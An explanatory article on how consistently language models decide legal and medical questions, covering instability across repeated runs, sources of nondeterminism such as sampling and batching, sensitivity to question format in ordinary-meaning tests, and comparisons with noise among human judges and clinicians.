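# Consistency and reliability of AI model decisions in law, medicine and other high-stakes settings

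## What consistency means and why law and medicine require it

Lawyers, law clerks, doctors and patients now ask questions of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of these questions ask for a decision, such as which party should win a dispute or how soon a patient needs care. A model is consistent if it gives the same decision whenever the relevant facts are the same. Researchers test this by giving a model the same case many times, or several versions of it, and comparing the decisions.

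A user gives a model a prompt, which is text containing the question and any instructions and documents. The model uses the prompt to calculate a probability for every possible next word (or piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A decision takes hundreds of these steps, and two runs from the same prompt can pick different words.

A dispute over public records in Colorado shows the result. A law partnership and the director of a recovery programme had been using criminal justice records to find people facing traffic and alcohol charges, and had sent them advertising by mail. A new state statute barred the release of names and addresses to anyone who meant to use them for direct solicitation. The advertisers challenged it on free speech grounds. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, distilled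 this problem from a real appeal of 1994, changed the names, and put the identical text to three models 20 times each. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words, to zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its more common answer in 12 of the 20 runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 11, and Google's Gemini 1.5 in 10, which is an even split. (Newer models have since replaced all three.)

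A legal expert who read pairs of opposed answers from the wider experiment found no unsound analysis in any of them. The outcome of the Colorado case depended largely on whether the restriction went further than the state's interest required, which is an ambiguous standard. Colorado won in the runs where a model concluded that the restriction met this standard, and the advertisers won in the others. A lawyer shown only one of these answers would have had no reason to suspect that other runs had reached the opposite result.

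### What may vary, and what should change the answer

In the Colorado experiment, only the run varied. A consistent model should also give the same decision when someone rewords the case, changes its non-material facts, or presents it in a different deployment context. A material fact is one that should affect the decision under the governing law or clinical standard. The advertisers' purpose in seeking the records is material, because the outcome under the statute depends on it, but the name of their town is not. The deployment context is the task, role and setting in which someone asks a model to decide. For example, a model might receive the same file with a law clerk's request for advice or as one item in an automated queue.

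Researchers often use two measures, stability and flip rate. Stability is the share of repeated runs on identical text that return the most common answer. If 14 of 20 runs return that answer, stability is 70%. When only two answers are possible, the minimum is 50%, which was Gemini 1.5's stability on the Colorado case. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes between two presentations of the same case. If a researcher rewrites 100 patients' messages in more hesitant language and 12 recommendations change, the flip rate is 12%.

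Neither number measures whether the decisions are right. In the table below, two imaginary systems each decide four invented claims for disability benefit, ten times per claim.

| Claim | Correct decision | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back injury, unable to work | Grant | Grant 10 | Grant 8, refuse 2 |
| 2. Same injury, working full time | Refuse | Grant 10 | Refuse 7, grant 3 |
| 3. Heart condition, unable to work | Grant | Grant 10 | Grant 8, refuse 2 |
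| 4. Same condition, working full time | Refuse | Grant 10 | Refuse 7, grant 3 |

System A has perfect stability and is wrong half the time. System B is right in 30 of its 40 decisions, a better average, but two in every ten people with a good claim lose it by chance. Real models come apart in the same way. Over the full set of 500 legal questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme assembled, GPT-4o contradicted itself on 43.0% and Claude 3.5 on only 10.6%, yet the two agreed with the real court about equally often, in 53.9% and 52.9% of their answers. (Low agreement is no surprise here, since every question came from an appeal on which the judges themselves had split.)

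Reliability is broader than consistency. A reliable system is consistent, accurate enough, and able to signal when a user should not trust its answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise treats consistency as one dimension of reliability, and warns that inconsistent approvals or denials erode users' trust. It measures outcome consistency by whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through a series of actions, regularly succeeds or regularly fails at the same task. This is slightly different from measuring whether the agent makes the same decision each time. Suppose a patient needs a same-day appointment, and a triage tool (one that decides how urgently a patient needs care and where) recommends rest at home in one run and an ambulance in the next. The tool has failed both times, so it counts as consistent by this measure, even though it gave the patient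 opposite instructions.

System A has another fault that repeated runs would never reveal, which is that it reaches the same decision on claims 1 and 2 even though they differ in a material fact. Consistency requires a decision to change when a material fact changes and to stay the same otherwise. A low flip rate is therefore desirable if the researcher has altered only the wording, but not if the researcher has altered the fact on which the case depends.

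### The reasons in law

In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart gives the leading precept of justice as "Treat like cases alike", and adds that it needs the complement "and treat different cases differently". He also points out that the precept is an empty form until someone establishes which likenesses count, since any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. In his example of homicide, it would be unjust to treat red-haired murderers differently from the rest, and equally unjust to treat the sane and the insane the same.

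Hart holds that, for anyone applying a rule, the law itself determines which differences between cases count. Researchers can therefore look up which differences are material before they change a case, which is what makes it possible to test a model. *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022) reads his idea of formal justice in the same way, as the precept that like cases be treated alike, combined with the legal criteria that give it content. Hart acknowledges that when people criticize the law itself, the law cannot settle which differences ought to matter, and people with different moral outlooks may never agree. An official can also administer an unjust law justly by applying it to all those, and only those, whom it covers. Consistency is therefore a virtue in applying a standard, but it is not evidence that the standard is good.

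For Hart, applying a law justly means taking seriously that the same general rule governs different cases, "without prejudice, interest, or caprice". A model that finds for Colorado in some runs and for the advertisers in others may have no prejudice or interest, but to the litigant the outcome looks much like caprice. Courts do not tolerate this in people. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall Judge James Shull, who resolved a hard child custody case with a coin toss. The Virginia Supreme Court permanently removed him from the bench, even though the coin may well have landed on a result that a careful judge could have defended.

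Precedent gives law a further reason to require consistency. In a common-law system, as the same authors note, a court's decision for one party moves the law towards finding for others in a similar position. That only works if later decision-makers recognise the similarity and respond to it in the same way. People also need notice, meaning a fair chance to foresee how the law will treat them. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) opens with Judge Marvin Frankel's 1973 complaint that most defendants awaiting sentence in federal court could not reliably predict whether they would get probation or years in prison.

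A serious objection to requiring consistency is that no set of rules can replace a judge's individual attention to the circumstances. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a report on American sentencing data, makes this point but also holds that a fair system should not produce widely different sentences for similar cases. These two demands conflict less than they seem to, because discretion lets a judge respond to more of the facts but does not justify deciding cases with the same facts differently.

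A harder objection is that some legal questions have no single right answer. *Caveat Lector* (2024), on language models in legal practice, starts from the premise that identical questions should yield identical answers, but concedes that where the law allows several approaches, some or all of a model's conflicting answers may be viable. Asking human lawyers would not settle the matter, since they may disagree too. This seems right about each answer taken singly, but a model that gives one confident answer to an evenly balanced question still misleads the user about how settled the law is, which is a failure of reliability even if none of its answers is wrong.

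### The reasons in medicine

Medicine has no exact counterpart to precedent, and clinicians expect to tailor treatment to the patient. Its demand for consistency comes mainly from the standard of care, the level of treatment that a competent clinician would give to a patient in that condition. This assumes that treatment depends on the patient's condition, not on the clinician's mood or the patient's wording. In practice the standard often rests on individual judgement, so if that judgement varies widely, the standard does too. For example, *Wide Variability in Emergency Physician Admission Rates* (Guterman, Lundberg et al., 2016) describes the attending physician's judgement as the traditional standard of care for deciding whom to admit from the emergency department.

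Medicine also requires consistency so that access to care is fair. Hart's remark about laws for the relief of poverty applies to hospital beds too, since they are meant to meet need and should be allocated according to need. *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* found that clinicians at the 25th percentile admitted 36.3% of their patients, while those at the 75th percentile admitted 48%. Some of that gap may reflect differences in the patients each clinician saw. To the extent that it does not, a patient's chance of a bed depends on which clinician is on duty.

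In medicine too, consistency requires a decision to change when the relevant facts change. A triage recommendation should stay the same when a patient rephrases a complaint, but it is just as important that it change when the patient mentions a new and dangerous symptom, because failing to change could cause serious harm.

### How consistent people are

Law and medicine both fall short of their own ideals of consistency, so a model should not be held to a standard of perfect agreement. Inconsistency in human judgment is usually called noise. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined noise as unwanted variability in judgment, and gave the example of disability claims whose outcomes depend on which judge decides them.

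strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes the three components of noise from *Noise*, the book Sunstein wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony. Level noise is the difference between people's averages, as when one judge generally sentences more harshly than another. Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases. For example, two judges may be equally severe on average while one is harder on fraud and the other on robbery. Occasion noise is variation within one person over time, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Noise*, pattern noise is usually larger than level noise.

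For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent identical case files to 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In 16 of the 20 files that represented the courts' ordinary business, the judges disagreed on whether the offender should go to prison. In one case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. Partridge and Eldridge acknowledge that using paper exercises with no real defendant may have slightly exaggerated the spread, though they found the same pattern among experienced judges handling familiar offences. Almost all the judges were severe in some cases and lenient in others, so removing the harshest and most lenient judges would have done little to reduce the disagreement.

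Clancy and colleagues measured these components by giving 16 invented cases to 208 federal judges across the country. Case characteristics explained 45% of the variation in prison terms. The judge's general tendency, which corresponds to level noise, explained 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, mostly from judges giving different weight to the same feature of a case (22.8% of all the variation). The judges disagreed most over how seriously to take fraud compared with bank robbery.

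Doctors seem to be similarly inconsistent. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice* reports that an emergency physician and a physician assistant chose the same level of urgency for 28 of 50 written cases, or 56%. Six other emergency physicians then reviewed 26 cases and all agreed on only 9. The researchers had chosen those 26 because they had already divided opinion, so the second result overstates the problem.

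These figures compare one person with another. Rerunning a model on identical text is more like asking the same person twice, which neither sentencing study did, but there is some evidence from pathology. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training course scored the same tumour samples on two days and matched their own earlier result 95.9% of the time at one cut-off and 91.4% at another. In a separate study of the same kind of scoring, *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, pairs of pathologists agreed in 75% of comparisons. The two studies differ in their samples and readers, but the gap suggests that specialists disagree with each other more often than with their own earlier judgments. Self-agreement falls on ambiguous material. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier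 work in which pathologists saw the same biopsy again after six months and repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, but for only 53% of benign samples with atypia (abnormal-looking cells).

Software removes noise, as many people hoped, when it applies a fixed statistical formula, because the same inputs then produce the same score every time. For such formulas, the first half of the subtitle of Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), "No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias", is fair. The Colorado case shows that language models can give different answers to the same inputs, though most lawyers and judges who use tools built on them assume otherwise, according to Blair-Stanek and Van Durme. A court system that replaced many judges with one model would lose the differences between judges, provided that everyone used the same model (the three in the experiment agreed with one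 another in only 70% to 79% of their answers). It would keep occasion noise, so the model could decide the same case differently within a single afternoon.

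## Why the same case can get different answers on repeated runs

Occasion noise in a language model has two causes. The software picks words partly at random, and the computers running the model do not always calculate the same probabilities from the same text. Either cause can change an early word in an answer, and every later word depends on it.

### Sampling and temperature

The model's probabilities for the next word begin as scores, which a formula called the softmax converts. The software then picks a word by a weighted random draw, which engineers call sampling. Temperature (T) enters the formula by dividing every score:

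probability of a word = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all words

Suppose a model has nearly finished its analysis of the Colorado case and only two continuations are plausible, "Colorado" with a score of 2.0 and "the advertisers" with 1.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 62% and 38%. At 0.3 they are 84% and 16%, and at 2 they are 56% and 44%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and picks the continuation with the highest score.

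Temperature therefore changes how often the software picks a word other than the top-ranked one, but not the ranking itself. At a temperature of zero, the scores in the example would still favour Colorado only slightly, but the user would see Colorado every time and would not learn how close the choice was.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, measured how temperature affects the consistency of models of different sizes. They put each multiple-choice question to openly available models ten times at each of three temperatures, and counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine of the ten times. The table gives the share of general knowledge questions on which each model was consistent. Size is the number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training.

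| Model | Size | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 7 billion | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 72 billion | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 98% | 96% | 94% |

The larger models probably assign nearly all the probability to one option, so even a random draw seldom selects another. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their consistency. Size is not decisive, since a small model with extra medical training (medllama3-v20) was consistent on 96% of questions at the lowest temperature on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers did not run the larger models on the medical questions, so their comparison by size covers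 only general-knowledge questions.

Consistent answers could still be wrong. BioMistral-7B, another small medical model, answered 75% of the medical questions consistently at the lowest temperature, but only 34% of those consistent answers were correct. Average scores also hid large changes in individual answers. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3 8B answered only a quarter of the general knowledge questions consistently. Its accuracy still stayed close to 52% in all ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A steady benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model would give one patient the same answer twice.

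### Why temperature zero leaves some variation

Even with no random draw, the same text can produce different answers because the scores can shift slightly between runs. A temperature of zero and a fixed seed (the starting number for the random draws) therefore don't guarantee the same answer, though *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that people commonly assume they do.

The variation between runs begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

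The forum post summarises a September 2025 article of the same title by Horace He and others, published on *Connectionism*, the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. They argue that results vary mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. When the batch changes size, the software may divide up the model's additions differently, which changes the rounding. Many engineers had instead blamed the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models, which do many additions in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains the article's argument, the individual GPU routines can give identical results every time for inputs of a fixed size and shape.

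A lawyer who submits the same question at nine and at noon may therefore get slightly different scores if more people are using the service at noon. Willison (2025) quotes the article's conclusion that this change in load is the main reason results vary on nearly all language model services, and that it also affects servers without GPUs.

He and his colleagues tested the explanation by running one prompt 1,000 times. They got 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's account. When the software used routines whose results do not depend on the batch, all the outputs matched. This is good evidence that batching caused the variation, and it shows that a provider can remove this variation if it accepts slower processing. But the test counted different texts, and texts that differ by a few words can still give the same decision.

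Rounding can change final answers as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test of twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, all without random sampling. On mathematics competition problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the combinations. Storing numbers with more digits almost eliminated the variation. The researchers found that in reasoning models the two most likely next words often have nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order.

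*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists driver versions and software library updates as causes. Over longer periods, a provider may put a different model behind the same name. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes that DeepSeek reassigned existing model names to its V4-Flash model on 24 April 2026, so the same request sent before and after that date could have reached two different models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest rounding, differing hardware and parallel processing as possible causes for the commercial models in their experiment, but they cannot confirm any of them because the companies keep the details of their systems private.

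### How one word can redirect a long answer

Once the software has added a word to an answer, it does not go back and replace it, although a model can write a correction later. For example, an analysis of the Colorado statute might reach the phrase "the restriction" with "leaves" and "prevents" almost tied as the next word. If the software picks "leaves", the sentence may go on to say that the restriction leaves advertisers free to reach the public in other ways, which makes the next paragraph more likely to find the restriction narrow enough. If it picks "prevents", the sentence may focus on the truthful letters that nobody can now send, and the analysis begins to favour the advertisers.

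A longer answer has more points at which a near-tie can go the other way. Suppose the chance of this is one in a thousand at each step. A single-letter answer would then change once in a thousand runs, while an 800-word analysis would diverge somewhere in about 55% of runs. Most of these divergences would be harmless, since different arguments can lead to the same conclusion. They matter most when the considerations on each side are close to balanced, as in a hard legal case.

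### Five hundred split appeals

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, whose experiment is the source of the Colorado case, measured how often the outcome itself changes on such questions. They started from 500 federal Courts of Appeals decisions in which a panel of judges had split two to one. They left out very long decisions, very short ones (which tend to depend on simple procedural points) and disputes under state law (which varies by state). OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with instructions to make both sides equally strong and not hint at who had won.

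The researchers gave each model each question 20 times and told it to think step by step. They then asked it, in a second request, to name the party that should prevail. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Temperature | Questions asked | Unstable on | Share, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0 | 500 | 53 | 10.6% ± 2.7 |
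| GPT-4o | 0 | 500 | 215 | 43.0% ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0 | 500 | 252 | 50.4% ± 4.4 |
| o1 | 1 | 50 | 14 | 28% ± 12 |

These shares count a question whose answers split 19 to 1 the same as one whose answers split evenly, so they do not measure the chance that a second run will reverse the first. Two further runs would disagree only about 10% of the time after a 19–1 split, against 50% after an even one. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a disproportionate number of questions just short of full stability. Twenty runs can also miss a rare reversal. If a model has a 2% chance of giving the minority answer on each run, about two-thirds of such tests would show it as perfectly stable.

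Surprisingly, o1 was more stable than GPT-4o. OpenAI fixed o1's temperature at 1, so its answers include random draws, and its longer chain of reasoning gives it more places to diverge. If the two models were equally unstable, a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that deeper reasoning may lead to the same conclusion more often, or that OpenAI may split up o1's calculations in a way that reduces variation. Fifty questions are too few to conclude much more, but the comparison suggests that a model's temperature setting is a poor guide to how stable its decisions will be.

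Every question had divided real judges, but only 24, under 5% of the set, were unstable on all of Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. That is about twice the 11.5 or so expected if instability on one model were unrelated to instability on the others. The models' stability scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 to 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

The question itself has some influence on whether a model's answers are stable. Of the 53 questions on which Claude 3.5 was unstable, 45% were also unstable on both of the other models, compared with the 22% expected by chance. But most of the instability was specific to one model, and no obvious feature of a question predicted it. The 24 questions that were unstable on all three models ranged from criminal law to pensions and tribal jurisdiction. Longer questions were less stable only on Gemini 1.5, and only slightly. A law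 firm therefore could not use one model to list the risky questions and rely on that list for another model. It would probably have to make a new list each time its provider replaced the model.

### Written opinions as a safeguard

Courts give written reasons partly so that other people can check their decisions. A lawyer who checked a language model's written analysis in the same way could catch an invented authority or a misreading of the statute, but could not tell from one sound opinion how another run would come out. The legal expert found that opposite answers were each soundly argued, though Blair-Stanek and Van Durme do not say how many pairs the expert read. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to particular arguments or interests.

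Judges can also reach different answers in the same case. Each of the 500 appeals produced two well-written opinions that disagreed. But the litigants in those appeals could read both opinions and see how the judges had voted, while someone who runs a model once sees a single opinion and no dissent. Judges also have to take account of their earlier reasoning when a similar case comes before them. A new run of a model has no access to the previous one unless someone puts it in the prompt.

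In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein respond to scholars and judges who favour using language models to interpret contracts and statutes, including a few who would have the models decide whole cases and write the opinions. They conclude that the models are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers. Instability seems most damaging to the proposal that models decide whole cases, because readers could not tell from a persuasive opinion whether the outcome came from the law or from chance.

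### Which legal tasks vary most

The 500 questions came from unusually hard cases, and routine legal work may be more stable. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks. It summarises the results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 from its author's study of "12,000 tests". The study ran each task 1,000 times, with settings chosen to make the output as consistent as possible, and checked whether the answers agreed in meaning rather than word for word.

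| Type of task | Consistency, complex version | Consistency, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Legal analysis of new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Legal research, with citations | below 26% | 21–75% |

This pattern fits the explanation that longer answers vary more between runs. A multiple-choice answer is short and often has one clearly correct option, while a research answer is long and the model can choose among many acceptable authorities. In both analysis and research, models were more consistent on simpler tasks, which had fewer and shorter parts.

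According to the article, the study counted answers to complex tasks as consistent only if the reasoning matched as well as the outcome, so two memos that reached the same conclusion on different grounds would count as inconsistent. This is a stricter test than asking which party should win, so the low percentages cannot be compared with Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's figures. At 1,000 runs per task, 12,000 runs would cover only twelve pairings of a model with a task, which is enough to measure precisely how often answers repeat but too few to represent legal work in general. The article reports ranges across the four models and does not explain how the study decided that two answers had the same meaning.

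One author describes AI inconsistency as random noise with no discernible trigger, unlike human inconsistency, which tends to follow physical and psychological patterns. This is plausible for any single reversal, since users can't see the server's load or predict a random draw, but some questions are more prone to reversals than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a minority of questions accounted for most of the instability when GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly compared pairs of answers to 29 non-legal questions at a temperature of 1. The models changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average, but the rate for the median question was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other. Their highest rates for a single question were 46% and 56%.

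### Evidence from newer models

The models in these legal experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and some of their successors are much more consistent, at least on other tasks. On clinical dilemmas, for instance, some newer models give nearly the same decision on every run. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) studied models judging other models' answers and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed only 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 5–10%. Both ran on the same infrastructure, so the servers are unlikely to explain the roughly fortyfold gap. Haiku is also the smaller model, which is another reason not to assume that larger models are more consistent.

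Models that return a decision directly can be steadier still. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes an October 2026 test that sent 50 comparisons twice to each of five such models. Four models made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. Two runs would miss many occasional reversals. The probabilities behind the choices also changed slightly between runs, which could matter to a user who acts only when a probability passes a set threshold.

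None of these tests involved hard questions of law. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) puts such questions, taken from real cases, to a range of leading models, mainly to test whether better advocacy changes their decisions. It advises anyone considering a model as a legal decision-maker to examine how persuadable and stable that specific model is. It is still unknown how often the flagship models of late 2026 would reverse themselves on the 500 appeals, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme have published their questions and code, so repeating the experiment would be straightforward.

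Agreement between repeated runs is only one kind of consistency. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a model can become more stable across repeated calls while becoming more sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Qwen-3.5-9B gave the same answers to questions about contracts whenever the researchers repeated a request unchanged. As many as 24 of 90 answers changed when they altered how the request was set up but kept the same contracts and questions.

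## How question format and case details change legal answers

A model's decision on a legal dispute can change depending on whether a lawyer asks a yes/no question or offers two options, and whether the prompt includes the whole contract or a single clause. Two lawyers with the same dispute will rarely write the same prompt, so they may get different decisions.

In an example drawn from the American case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a contractor named John has insurance that covers claims arising from his "landscaping" work. He installs an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard. A few years later the daughter hurts herself on it, and the family successfully sues him. Whether his insurer must pay depends on whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. The table lists five things that could vary between two prompts about this example.

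| What varies | Example | Should it affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the question | "Is John covered?" or a choice between A and B | No, unless the new question moves the burden of proof |
| Order of the options | "Covered" comes first or second | No |
| Order of the arguments | The insurer's case comes before or after John's | No |
| Amount of material | The clause alone or the whole policy | Only if the added text bears on the question |
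| Details of the parties | John's trade, name or nationality | His trade may, because the policy covers a type of work; his name and nationality should not |

### The proposal to ask models what words mean

American judges often read a contract or statute according to its ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary English speakers would understand it. To find that meaning, they usually rely on intuition and dictionaries, and sometimes on surveys or large collections of real text. In a 2024 concurring opinion in *Snell*, Judge Kevin Newsom described another method, asking language models, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?"

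He argued mainly that models learn from an enormous range of English, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, and so can predict how ordinary people use words. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, he asked models about "physically restrained" because the court had to decide whether the phrase covers threatening someone with a gun. By then he described models as an aid to use alongside dictionaries. The legal scholars David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel also support the method, arguing that it need not be perfectly accurate as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives.

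*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that Newsom's question about landscaping assumes that the term has one correct meaning and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics dispute the second assumption, but the first is also doubtful. If 55 of 100 ordinary speakers think installing a trampoline is landscaping and 45 do not, a model's one-word answer hides the disagreement that brought the parties to court.

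Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested the second assumption in *Prompting from the bench* (earlier titled *Not ready for the bench*). They held that before a judge could use a model in this way, its answers should stay the same despite small changes in how someone asks the question, and should match the judgements of ordinary readers.

### One clause in nine formats

The researchers tested 15 models on 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies, presenting each scenario in nine formats. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and a 2023 version of GPT-4. None was a reasoning model. The researchers set the temperature to zero and took each model's decision from the probabilities of its first word, without letting it write an analysis.

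The table below puts John's claim in each of the nine formats. The third column gives the decisions of an imaginary model that ignores the facts and always answers "yes" or "A". The last column shows how often a real model's answer in that format differed from its majority answer for the same scenario. These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts, over 2,070 model-scenario pairs.

| Question about John | Decision if the answer is always "yes" or "A" | Against the model's own majority |
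|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | Covered | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | Covered | 13% |
| Is he not covered, yes or no? | Not covered | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | Covered | 24% |
| A. Not covered. B. Covered. | Not covered | 24% |
| A. Covered. B. Not covered. | Covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | Covered | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | Not covered | 50% |
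| Do you disagree that he is covered? | Not covered | 61% |

A model gave the same decision in all nine formats in only 9 of the 2,070 pairings. Adding the word "not" to a question about agreement caused one of the larger shifts, a 46-percentage-point change in the share of scenarios that Llama 3.3 70B Instruct judged to be covered.

The facts of the case probably had no influence on some of these models' answers. Three models gave the same decision on all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes/no question, and Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks. One of the three was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model. Across the nine formats, its answers split five to four on 129 of the scenarios, the same split that the imaginary model in the table would produce. When the facts don't influence a model's answer, the question format determines it.

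GPT-4 did much better, though it was also inconsistent. It gave the same decision in seven or eight of the nine formats on 120 scenarios, but in all nine formats on only five scenarios. It may have misread some of the questions, since people also find "do you disagree that he is not covered?" hard to follow. The researchers therefore repeated the count without the four formats that had produced the most minority answers. GPT-4 then gave the same decision in all five remaining formats on 92 of 138 scenarios, or two-thirds. On the other third, a lawyer could still have changed its decision by switching between five fairly natural questions.

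Because the format of a question can change a model's answer, a party with an interest in the outcome has a reason to try several formats and show the court only the most favourable answer. Critics call this "prompt shopping". A judge who saw only the final question and answer could not detect it.

### Order of options and order of arguments

Two of the formats differ only in which option comes first. Minority answers occurred in 39% of pairings when "covered" was listed first and in 24% when it was listed second, so reversing the options must have changed the decision in at least 15% of pairings. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research in which the probability a model gave an option depended on the option's position and the wording of its label.

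The order of the arguments could have a similar effect. Courts have rules about which side speaks first, but no rule gives the first argument more weight. A researcher could test this directly by swapping the order of the two sides' arguments in the 500 appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme assembled, counting how many outcomes change, and subtracting the number that change when the model is given the same text again. Evidence about the order of options cannot replace this test, because choosing between two labels is much simpler than weighing two arguments.

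### Whether models agree with ordinary readers

To test the second condition, Purushothama and colleagues used an existing survey in which more than 1,300 American native speakers of English had judged the same scenarios, with about 30 judgements per scenario. They compared the share of people who thought each claim was covered with the strength of each model's preference for that answer. They measured the match with R², which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in people's judgements that the model's preferences account for.

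Even in their best formats, GPT-4 reached only 0.60 and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 0.52. No other model exceeded 0.27. The format mattered here too, and in one format Llama preferred "covered" more strongly for claims that fewer people thought were covered. GPT-4's preferences predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, but only after the researchers used the survey answers to choose the best cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%.

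One of GPT-4's errors involved an artist named Belinda, whose policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. She filled her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracked, and paint ran through the floor and damaged her walls. Only 17% of people thought that the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly preferred "covered". The prompt had told it to consider just how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub plausibly is one. The people in the survey answered a broader question, whether the policy covered the claim, and many may have noticed that paint is not water. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore be another effect of how the question was asked. (People could also answer "can't decide", an option the models did not have.)

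Another study, by Eric Martínez, reached a more favourable conclusion from similar numbers. In real cases about ordinary meaning, GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez concludes that models can track the lay consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time and does not reliably indicate when. Both points can be right, since Martínez compares the models with judges, while his critics ask whether the models are reliable enough for a court to use as evidence.

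### The proponents' reply

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which defends the use of models in interpretation, criticizes an experiment by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi. Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions and found that models' answers were highly sensitive to the wording. The paper objects that he reports how widely the answers spread, not how often the verdict changes. This is a fair objection to a measure based on probabilities, since John still wins if rewording a question lowers a model's confidence that he is covered from 95% to 70%. But it does not apply to the nine-format experiment, which counted changed verdicts.

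*Generative Gap Filling* also argues that people can measure a model's uncertainty and use it to decide when to rely on the model. For instance, a judge could ask about John's policy in several formats and disregard the model if its answers conflict. This would expose much of the instability described above and make prompt shopping harder, but it would not protect against a model that gives the same wrong answer in every format.

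The proponents also cite evidence that models reproduce ordinary people's legal judgements, including Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025). But the article notes that even if a model's ratings rise and fall with people's when the facts change, a model's 4 on a rating scale may not mean the same as a person's 4. This matters because policymakers would probably rely on the ratings themselves.

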